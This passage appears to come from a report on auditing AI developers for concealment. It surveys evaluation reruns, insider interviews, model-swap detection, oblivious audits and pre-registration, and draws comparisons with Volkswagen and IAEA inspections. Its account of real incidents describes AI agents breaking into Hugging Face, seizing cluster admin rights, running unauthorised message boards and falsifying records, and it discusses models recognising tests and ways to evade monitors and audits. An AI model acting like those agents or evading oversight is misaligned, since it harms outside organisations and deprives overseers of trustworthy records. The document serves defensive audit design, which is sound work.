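Network records help check claims about isolation. If the developer says a sandbox had no outside connection, the firewall or the internet provider should have no record of traffic from it. Records from the other end of a connection are better, because the developer doesn't control them. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days of the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face also reported it cut off the agents on 13 July, and METR found that OpenAI's transcripts supported this date.

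Outside records often don't exist, though, because the other party noticed nothing. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July 2026 and by the next day had identified the three break-ins by its models. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity, so an auditor relying on victims' complaints would have missed both break-ins.

Two matching records give weaker confirmation if the same person or agent could have altered both. METR's copy of the message board dated from 20 July, and OpenAI had said publicly that agents obtained administrator permissions on the cluster running the board by 19 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. An auditor should ask who could write to each record, and when, before treating matching records as proof.

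These comparisons work for activities that use a lot of resources, but changing a monitoring setting or rewriting a risk assessment uses almost none. Chip-hours also show that a job ran but not what it did, and they can't reveal work on machines that the records don't cover.

### Repeating an earlier evaluation

The auditor can also run an old test again. Suppose the model passed 124 of 200 tasks before the notice (62%) and 96 of 200 after it (48%). Anyone who runs a test twice will get slightly different scores, so the auditor first asks whether chance could explain a drop of 14 percentage points. Across both rounds the model passed 220 of 400 tasks, or 55%. The standard test divides the drop by the typical size of a chance difference:

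z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.14 / 0.050 ≈ 2.8

If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 200 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 4 to 24 points, so something probably changed, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

This calculation treats the two sets of tasks as separate random samples. If both rounds used the same 200 tasks, the auditor should instead count the tasks whose result flipped. If 40 went from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass, the right figure is (40 − 12) / √(40 + 12), or about 3.9, which is stronger evidence. The auditor should also check what the 40 newly failed tasks have in common. If 31 of them need a network connection, the auditor should look at the network rules next.

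The score can't show why the model did worse. The developer may have substituted a more cautious model or moved to a newer version. Someone may have tightened the scoring code, shortened the time limit or removed a tool. The sandbox may have been slow that day, so tasks timed out. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently.

If the developer kept the March model and the March environment, the auditor can narrow this down by running every combination:

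| | March environment | June environment |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 62% | 49% |
| June model | 61% | 48% |

In this invented result, the score falls by 13 points whenever the environment changes and by only 1 point when the model changes, which is well within chance. The cause is therefore in the environment. The auditor can then identify the component responsible by restoring one at a time, such as the scoring code or the tools, until the score recovers. The timeline may show who changed that component, but the auditor still has to learn why from people and documents.

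The direction of the change matters too. In a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, a lower score makes the model look safer, so a sudden drop after the notice would suit a developer that wanted to release it. A developer would have no obvious reason to want a lower score on a test of ordinary usefulness, so a drop there is more likely to come from a fault.

An unchanged score is weaker reassurance than it seems. With 200 tasks in each round, the auditor would miss a real drop of 5 points about five times out of six. Catching such a drop 80% of the time would take around 1,500 tasks per round. Repeating many evaluations also raises the risk of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and an auditor repeats 20 independent tests, there is about a 9% chance that at least one will give a z of 2.8 or more in either direction. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand which tests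 matter most, and use fresh tasks to rerun any test that gives a surprising result.

Evaluations also can't reveal changes that don't affect the model's answers, such as deleted logs or temporary monitoring. Sometimes the auditor can't repeat a test. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from checking how the model would behave in a similar situation. The Decoder reports that METR had argued, in a proposal published on 28 July, that outside investigators need to be able to run the models involved.

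### Interviews and reports from insiders

Staff know things that no system records, such as why a colleague changed a setting. The auditor should use the change history to choose whom to interview, so that the developer doesn't choose, and should interview each person separately. Questions about events work better than questions about conclusions. The auditor can check the answer to "When did you last edit the network rules, and who asked you to?", but people will mostly answer "Is the sandbox secure?" with an opinion.

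In the invented case, the auditor might ask three engineers about the transcripts deleted on 3 June. If two remember crashed runs and the third remembers a manager's message asking for a tidy-up before the visit, the auditor should look for the message. The contradiction alone doesn't show that anyone lied, because people forget, and each engineer may know only part of what happened.

Interviews can also point to events outside the data that the developer supplied. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, weeks before the first transcripts in the dataset. OpenAI gave the same account in a public talk.

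Staff are less reliable on matters of degree. In interviews and informal polls for METR's study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, employees with access to the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but an auditor with only the polls might have reached a very different conclusion.

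Some employees will speak only if their manager never finds out. The auditor should give them a way to make contact without using the developer's laptops or chat system, and should tell them how much legal protection they have, which may be little. The auditor should treat an insider's report as a lead and confirm it with records, while protecting the source. For example, if an employee reports deleted transcripts in one project, the auditor can request the storage records of ten projects so that the request doesn't reveal who spoke.

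Evidence from insiders fails when only one or two people know about a change and they won't talk. It can also fail if everyone believes a false account, for example because a manager told the whole team that a deletion was routine. A lack of insider reports is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened, particularly at a company where staff fear retaliation or hold valuable shares.

### Three reviews at AI companies in 2026

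Outsiders have used some of these checks inside AI companies. In the three best-documented reviews, the evaluators were investigating whether AI agents could evade monitoring, or what agents had done in an incident, rather than whether the developer was concealing anything. The companies invited them in, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that either company altered anything to mislead them.

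| Review | Evaluators | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | One from METR | Three weeks, reported in March | Substantial access to a subset of monitoring and security systems, with staff to answer questions |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | One from METR, one from Redwood | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, monitor settings and documents, and interviews with about a dozen staff |
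| Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six days in three visits, 29 July to 16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board, and talks with nine researchers |

At Anthropic, METR's evaluator attacked the monitoring system to find its weak points and wrote a 26-page report for the company. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed, and suspected that roughly 5 to 20 basic ones remained. METR's public account mentions no comparison with an earlier state of the system, and the exercise didn't need one, because it tested how well the monitoring worked at the time. If a developer had improved the system the week before, the test would have been just as useful, but an auditor looking for alterations would have needed to know about the improvement.

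He also thought that investigators reviewing the records afterward would probably catch most attacks by an agent, provided nobody had tampered with the monitoring first. The same condition applies to an auditor who relies on a developer's records.

During the second review, OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system being evaluated, so the evaluators set their first day, 21 July, as a cut-off. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, explain that they assessed the system as it existed on and before that date and did not evaluate the changes in progress. The cut-off made it clear which version their conclusions described. Without it, a finding from the first week might have been wrong by the third.

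The drawback of a cut-off is that later changes are not assessed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this. An auditor looking for alterations would also have to study changes made after the cut-off, because alterations made in response to the visit would appear there. It is probably best to freeze a copy on the cut-off date, assess the copy, and keep a separate list of all later changes.

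The evaluators at OpenAI were escorted on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises. They wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to the news outlet CNA, OpenAI could redact sensitive information and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. These terms may suit a search for vulnerabilities, where publishing details could help an attacker, but they would be a serious weakness in an inspection for concealment, because readers could not tell whether the developer had removed the main finding.

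The Hugging Face investigation came closest to the checks in this section, since the investigators had to reconstruct past events from incomplete and partly falsified records. But they were concerned with falsification by AI agents, and relied largely on OpenAI's word for its own honesty. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction, but the investigators could not fetch data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.

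How OpenAI selected the transcripts also affected what the investigators could conclude. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196, including some from the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. A simple rule is much easier for an outsider to check. An auditor should propose the search, watch someone run it, and note how many results it returns.

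The scope left out events after 13 July, OpenAI's own investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards. METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any invited evaluator will feel this pressure, but an auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

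METR has done more work at Anthropic since then, but a short search found no published METR report on the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, doesn't include one either. This is weak evidence that no report exists, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report. The Indian Express mentions a METR "probe" into the hacking incidents by AI agents and describes the research study as separate.

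The checks reviewers can carry out depend on their access. For another of METR's reviews at Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers who have only a report can look for contradictions within it but can't carry out any of the checks described here.

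METR also had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under the broader access Anthropic announced in October, the METR team may publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. If the team examines the July incidents under those terms, it could compare Anthropic's account with the company's internal records.

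## Checking that the tested model is the model in use

A sound evaluation environment is of little use to an auditor if the model running in it isn't the one that customers or staff use. A developer can route the auditor's questions to a more cautious model during the audit, or replace the approved model afterwards. It can also train many models and submit the one that does best on the test. In that case the tested model is the deployed one, so its fingerprint will match.

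An auditor who holds a hash of the model and can get attestation from the machines that serve customers can easily catch most swaps. But many auditors can only send questions and read the answers, and the checks in this section are mainly for them.

A company that can see an auditor's questions can prepare for them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Japanese regulators were searching the library for scams, using keywords and celebrity names. Meta worked out which terms they used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators then found fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of verifying its advertisers systematically.

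### Changing the model after the audit

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, treat an audit as a game between an auditor and a company. The company's model answers yes or no about each person, for example on whether to grant a loan. The auditor wants to know whether it treats two groups alike, and measures the gap between their approval rates:

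μ = P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 2)

The game has three steps:

1. The company declares a model class *H*, the set of models it might be using, such as all decision trees of a certain depth.
2. The auditor sends questions and can choose each one in light of the earlier answers. Together the questions form the audit set *S*. The company answers them with a model *h*.
3. The company may then switch to any other model *h′* in *H* that gives the same answers on *S*, so that *h′*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*.

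The condition in step 3 is called the *consistency constraint*. It exists because the auditor could expose a careless switch by repeating the old questions.

The auditor wants to limit how much damage a switch can do. The *μ-diameter* measures this as the largest difference in μ between any two models in *H* that agree with the answers the auditor has seen. Since μ runs from −1 to 1, the diameter can't exceed 2.

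Now suppose the company's model is so flexible that *H* contains every possible way of answering. Godinot and colleagues prove that the diameter is then

2 − (share of group 1 in *S* + share of group 2 in *S*)

For example, take two groups of 500 people. The auditor asks about 50 people from each group and finds that the model approves 25 from each, so the gap in approval rates is zero. The company then switches to a model that repeats those 100 answers, approves everyone else in group 1 and rejects everyone else in group 2. Group 1's approval rate is now 475 out of 500, or 95%, and group 2's is 25 out of 500, or 5%. The gap is now 90 percentage points, and the new model still satisfies the constraint. The company could also have produced a 90-point gap in the other direction, so the diameter is 1.8.

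The formula depends only on how many people the auditor asks about in each group, not on who they are or what the model answered. An auditor who picks people at random in the same proportions therefore gets the same protection as one using the best possible strategy. In such a flexible class, the answer about one person implies nothing about the next. Answers are more informative in a rigid class, such as one where the company can only use a cut-off on income. The auditor can then find the cut-off with a few well-chosen questions, and the company can hardly move it afterwards without changing an answer.

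Random sampling still gives an accurate picture of the model that answered. It just can't tie the company to that model.

No real model can fit every possible set of answers, so Godinot and colleagues also consider models that can fit any answers on an audit set of limited size and still make few errors elsewhere. Large models can often do this. For these models, the proof gives only a lower bound on the diameter, which again depends on the group proportions and not on the choice of questions.

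They then tested four types of model (linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees) with about 500 settings on three datasets, auditing a random 10% of each. More flexible models left more room for manipulation. On the datasets about income and students' exam results, the diameter came close to 2 for the most flexible models. The effect was weaker on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. Simple models left very little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets.

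The proof relies on strong assumptions. The answers are yes or no, there are two groups, and the auditor knows which group everyone belongs to. The company knows what the auditor is measuring, but it answers truthfully with *h* during the audit and cheats only afterwards. The auditor also knows *H*; otherwise it would have to allow for every possible model, which is the worst case.

Nobody has extended the proof to large language models, which write text and may word the same answer differently each time. But "a large neural network" is a very loose description of a model class, so the auditor of a language model is probably no better protected than in the worst case.

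The game also has only one round and lets the company keep its model file private. An auditor can change both by getting a hash commitment to the file before testing and returning later with new random questions that the replacement model has not been fitted to.

### Hiding which questions belong to the audit

The 2024 game assumes that the company answers honestly while the auditor is asking. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper drops this assumption and lets the company falsify any answer it likes without touching its deployed model. In an ordinary audit this is cheap. If the true gap is *d*, the auditor tolerates a gap of ε, and the smaller group has *n*ₘᵢₙ people in the audit set, the company needs to falsify at least

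(|*d*| − ε) × *n*ₘᵢₙ answers

With 400 questions split evenly between the groups, hiding one percentage point of unfairness takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 false answers.

An *oblivious audit* hides the 400 questions in a larger set. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from a database without the owner learning which entry it was:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a candidate set of, say, 2,000 cases.
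2. The company runs its model on all 2,000 and sends the auditor a digest that commits it to the answers.
3. The auditor picks 400 cases at random. For each one it sends an encrypted list of zeros with a single one marking the position it wants.
4. The company multiplies its table of answers by the encrypted list, without being able to read it, and returns the result. Only the auditor can decrypt it.

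Because the company doesn't learn which 400 answers the auditor has seen, it must falsify answers across the whole candidate set to deceive the auditor. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

To catch it, the auditor plants *canaries*, cases whose true answer it already knows, perhaps from asking as an ordinary customer. Suppose there are *k* canaries, the company fails to recognise each one with probability *q*, and it falsifies *m* of its *N* answers. The chance of catching at least one false answer is

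1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*N*)ᵏ

The paper applies these formulas to three datasets, for a company that wants to hide half of its unfairness. The figures below are for 50 canaries and *q* = 0.8.

| What the model predicts, and the groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
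| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection is hard in the last row because the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the cases and the initial gap was tiny.

The improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. The auditor's random sample may look worse than the candidate set as a whole, so a company that wants to pass reliably has to overcorrect. By the paper's formula, the safety margin it needs is larger than the tolerated gap in all seven set-ups tested. The calculation therefore assumes that the company erases its entire gap, twice as much as it needed to hide, which roughly doubles the share of answers it falsifies. A bolder company could reduce the gap only to the limit. It would falsify about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the canaries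 would be no better at catching it, but it would fail the audit about half the time. The method is still a real gain for the auditor, because a dishonest company must either risk failing the audit or falsify more answers and risk being caught by the canaries.

The cryptography takes little time. One retrieval took about 1 millisecond from a 128 KiB database of answers and 3.6 seconds from an 8 GiB one, not counting the preparation. Running the model on all the extra cases costs more. That expense hardly matters for a loan model, but if testing an AI agent costs $50 per task, going from 400 tasks to 2,000 adds $80,000.

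The company also knows the whole candidate set, so it could treat those 2,000 people fairly and everyone else badly. Godinot and colleagues therefore stress that the set must be large and representative. Only the canaries connect the answers to the model that real customers use.

### Submitting the model that happens to pass

A developer may not need to swap the tested model for another. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can get the answers it wants because many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree on particular cases. In *soft manipulation*, the developer trains many reasonable models and keeps the one that suits it. In *hard manipulation*, it trains one model normally and then edits the model's internal numbers by hand.

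Chou and colleagues prove that hard manipulation can change a single prediction to almost any value without changing the other scored predictions, as long as the model has enough parameters. In a tree-based model, the edits to different leaves cancel out for everyone except the target. On four datasets covering credit, income and reoffending, the method could reverse the decision for any person in the validation data except one, while keeping the model's error within 1% of the original.

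Soft manipulation is weaker but harder to catch. The researchers trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset and kept those whose error was within 1% of a reference model's. For 4.6% of people in the income data and 48.5% in a small German credit dataset, at least one of these models reversed the decision. Further checks on accuracy and fairness lowered the figures to 3.4% and 35.0%.

These are small models making decisions about individuals, whereas an AI developer would usually want a better overall score on a safety test. The researchers' wildfire example is closer to the developer's case. The estimated share of the risk of extreme fire growth in California attributable to climate change was 32% with a reference model, but ranged from −11% to 48% among similarly accurate models.

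The analysis then asks what an auditor could catch with different amounts of information. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The ability to question the model | Missed | Missed |
| Training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| A plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

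An auditor can detect hand-edited weights by rerunning the training code, which produces the unedited model. Questioning the model doesn't expose the edits, because the edited model answers consistently. Rerunning the code doesn't detect cherry-picking, however, because it reproduces the chosen model exactly. To detect that, the auditor needs to know about the models the developer discarded.

*Pre-registration* deals with this by having the developer commit to a plan before training or testing, as drug trials already do. For an AI model, the plan should list the versions the developer will consider, the tests it will run on each, and the rule for choosing between them. Without the rule, the developer could still choose whichever version it liked. The auditor keeps a hash of the plan and later checks that the submitted model is the one the rule picks.

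Suppose a developer tests 30 versions of a model on 200 safety questions each, and every version has a true failure rate of 10%. The best version will typically fail only about 6% by luck alone. If the developer reports just that result, the model looks much safer than it is. With a plan, the auditor would know about the other 29 versions. Testing the chosen version on new questions would also help, because its failure rate should return to about 10%. New questions won't help if the developer picked a version that is genuinely better on this kind of test but worse on something the auditor didn't measure.

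The table is based on the assumption that severe penalties deter developers from lying outright. A developer willing to lie could train models in secret before registering its plan, and the auditor would then need records of computing use to find the hidden training runs.

Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards on models used for high-stakes decisions, in fields such as insurance, credit and hiring. They used a language model for the initial search, so they may have missed some. Every field required documentation, and most allowed a regulator or court to ask for code or data. None required pre-registration. A fixed plan may be impractical for models that change constantly, so Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions of these models so that an investigator can examine the one that made a disputed decision.

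### Measuring outside the official test: Volkswagen

All these methods concern what happens during the audit. An auditor can also compare the model's behavior in the audit with its behavior in ordinary use, as researchers did with Volkswagen's diesel cars.

In 2013 a team at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both met the limit on the standard laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly kept within the limit on the road as well.

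Volkswagen had installed software in its cars that recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the full emission controls during a test and reduced them on the road. The company said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Regulators would have got a clean result however many times they repeated the laboratory test.

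The road measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. The team published its results in May 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and carried out a recall. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen did not admit what it had done until September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for the following year's diesel models. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. It also admitted that a software update it had presented to customers as an improvement had made the cars better at recognising tests.

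An AI auditor can copy the road test by sending the same questions through the official audit channel and through ordinary customer accounts. If the answers differ, the auditor has to rule out innocent causes, just as the regulators did. This test is harder to hide than a road test. Volkswagen couldn't tell that researchers were driving one of its cars, but customer accounts run on the developer's own servers, and the developer may work out who owns them. The accounts should have no visible link to the auditor, and the questions should resemble normal use. The agreement should allow such accounts in general terms without identifying them.

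### Comparing the answers from two channels

A language model rarely gives the same answer twice, so the auditor has to compare whole collections of answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several ways to do this. One of them, model equality testing, scores how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). If *x* and *x′* are answers from the audit channel, and *y* and *y′* are answers from a customer account, the test statistic is

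average similarity(*x*, *x′*) + average similarity(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average similarity(*x*, *y*)

The measured difference between the two channels' answers is close to zero if both channels serve the same model in the same way. To judge whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the channels many times and recalculates the difference each time.

Cai and colleagues found that methods relying on text alone have serious weaknesses. They trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed copies, using 10,000 answers from each version, and accuracy was 49% to 52%, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name didn't work well either, because a hidden instruction can make it give another model's name. Model equality testing detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. A provider can also recognise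 well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, or swap models for a fraction of requests.

A developer can hide a model swap more effectively by making it for only a fraction of requests. Suppose a full swap would lower the refusal rate from 42% to 32%. An auditor would need about 370 questions per channel to have an 80% chance of noticing. If the developer swaps the model for only one request in ten, the difference shrinks to 1 percentage point and the auditor needs roughly 37,000 questions per channel.

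Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, get around this by looking for individual odd answers instead of a change in the average. The auditor needs a copy of the model that the provider claims to use. For each answer the auditor calculates how surprising its tokens are under that model. If *s* is the surprise of each token, *H* is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and σ² is the expected variance, the answer's score is

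*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

Honest providers run the same model with different settings, especially *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. The method finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more such answers than an honest provider would produce under any of 16 to 19 common configurations.

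The team, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested the method on 26 honest services that offered one of two open models. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of them. One audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. They then created artificial mixtures in which another model wrote 10% of the answers, about 20 out of 200. The results for Qwen3.8-27B were:

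| Substitute model | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

In the last case, with long answers, the detection rate stayed at 7% even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped. Model equality testing and a newer method detected none of the 10% mixtures they were tried on. The newer method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks where each answer ranks among answers generated by the auditor's own copy of the model. A competing team made the comparison, adapting both methods to allow for the same range of honest settings.

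The failures matter because a developer preparing for an inspection would probably use a model very similar to its normal one, perhaps the same model with extra safety training or a new instruction. One service openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. Such alarms would be useful to an auditor looking for hidden instructions, even though a customer checking the model's identity would call them false.

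The method also requires the model's weights. If the model is proprietary, the auditor would need the developer to run the calculation under supervision, on a file whose hash the auditor already holds.

### What a study of resellers found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for substitution by unofficial resellers, which offer access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, often in countries where the official service isn't available. The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers, 24 services in all. They didn't contact the resellers beforehand because contact might have changed what the services did.

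Their main method sends a model specially designed questions and compares its answers with those of known models. The answers from 11 of the 24 services (46%) matched a different model better than the advertised one. Some of these apparent substitutions would save the reseller money. Two resellers' GPT-5, for example, looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But two of the 11 services matched a larger model than the one advertised, which would save the reseller nothing, so some matches may be errors.

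To estimate the error rates, the researchers set up three honest services and three dishonest ones.

| | Specially designed questions | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per service | 100 | 600 |
| Honest service wrongly flagged | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Substitution missed | 5.0% | 18.7% |

The dishonest services copied kinds of substitution that the study had already found, so the tests might do worse against a new one.

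A service can also pass the identity test but behave very differently. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasons before answering, but couldn't confirm it. An auditor should therefore check the model's identity and also compare the behaviour it cares about, such as how often each channel helps with a dangerous request.

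The study could use the official service as its reference because only the resellers were under suspicion. If an auditor suspects the developer, there is no such reference. When the audit channel and the customer accounts give matching results, the developer may be honest, or it may have recognised that both were being used for testing. The model itself may also have detected the test.

### Watching a model before anyone announces an inspection

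An auditor can build its own baseline by querying a public model regularly, long before the notice period begins. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly queries to 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months. The project used the probabilities that some services report for each token, and identified 37 suspected changes in 29 services. Nobody could confirm them all. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

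Many services don't report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the model's answers. It searches for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then visibly shift its answers. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

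If the service customers use changes two days after the developer learns of an inspection, the auditor can look up that date in the developer's change history, though the change may be a routine update. If that service stays the same but the audit channel doesn't match it, the auditor should ask which model each one runs.

These checks require customer accounts, so they don't work for a model that only the developer's own staff use. For such a model, the auditor could take a random sample of last month's staff requests from logs whose hashes it already holds, send those requests to the model under audit, and compare the new answers with the recorded ones.

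## How nuclear inspectors examined cleaned and demolished sites

An auditor who arrives after a system is gone, with no earlier record of it, can only look for a *residual trace*, evidence of earlier activity that survives an attempt to remove it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, have faced this problem several times, reaching suspect buildings months or years after the owner emptied, refitted or demolished them. At some sites, a few specks of uranium were enough to disprove a government's account. At others, the inspectors could show that someone had altered the site, but not what had happened there.

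### What a cotton cloth can pick up

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas at high speed in centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while nuclear weapons need about 90%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched.

Every nuclear process releases a little material, however tightly the operator seals it, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*. Inspectors collect this material by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths 10 cm square, which they then seal in plastic bags. They take check samples first to rule out contamination from their own gloves. Outdoors, or where a building has been demolished, they collect soil and plants. The laboratory replaces the site's name with a code before analysts at the IAEA or one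 of 16 partner laboratories examine the sample.

In *bulk analysis*, the analysts measure the whole cloth, which is more sensitive but gives only an average. In *particle analysis*, they vacuum particles off the cloth and measure them one at a time. This can reveal a particle's enrichment and age, the process that produced it, and whether it has been in a reactor, according to the IAEA. Particle analysis is useful when a cloth carries particles from several sources, which bulk analysis would average together. Ordinary soil contains natural uranium, so analysts also look for signs that someone has chemically processed the uranium.

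Cleaning rarely removes everything because the particles are small and numerous. A ball of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre wide weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram, so one gram could form about 170 billion of them. If a process spilled one gram in this form and a cleaner removed 99.99% of it, about 17 million particles would remain. The IAEA's instruments can detect less than one trillionth of a gram in a sample. Stephan Vogt, who heads its sample laboratory, compared a nuclear facility to a kitchen, where some dust always remains no matter how much anyone cleans (IAEA).

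A clean sample is weaker evidence than a contaminated one. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, points out that each sample shows only what was at the spot where the inspector took it. Inspectors may therefore miss contamination if they wipe the wrong wall.

### How much notice the IAEA gives

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that widens the IAEA's access beyond the nuclear facilities a country has declared. Under it, the agency must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds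 that the two hours can be shorter in exceptional circumstances.

The IAEA notifies the government, which then has to tell whoever runs the site. American law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, requires the government to notify the owner or occupant in writing as soon as possible after the IAEA's request. The people who could alter a site may therefore have almost the full 24 hours of notice.

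These limits apply only where the protocol is in force and the government respects it. In the cases below, inspectors waited weeks, months or years.

| Site | Time before the inspectors took samples | Alteration | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Iran | About 6 months after they first asked | Renovation | Low- and high-enriched uranium |
| Turquzabad, Iran | About 5 months after Israel named the site | Removal of containers | Processed natural uranium |
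| Dair Alzour, Syria | 9 months after the bombing, 7 weeks after they asked | Burial of the ruins under a new building | Processed natural uranium |
| Lavizan-Shian, Iran | At least 3 months after the demolition | Demolition and removal of soil | No nuclear material |
| Parchin, Iran | More than 3½ years after they asked | Demolition, earth-moving and new asphalt | Two particles, too few to interpret |

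### Three sites where traces survived

Kalaye Electric was a small complex in Tehran known as a watch factory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. The IAEA asked to take samples there in February 2003, after public reports of enrichment work. Iran replied that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records that Iran also argued it did not have to allow such a visit without an Additional Protocol. Inspectors saw part of the complex in March, when officials kept one building closed and claimed to have no keys. They saw the rest in May but could not take samples until August.

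By then the premises had been considerably modified. Iran said it was converting a storage building into a laboratory, and the IAEA warned in its August 2003 report that the work could make the sampling less accurate. The samples nevertheless contained enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock. The agency presented the results on 16 September. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, Iran admitted in a letter dated 21 October that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye.

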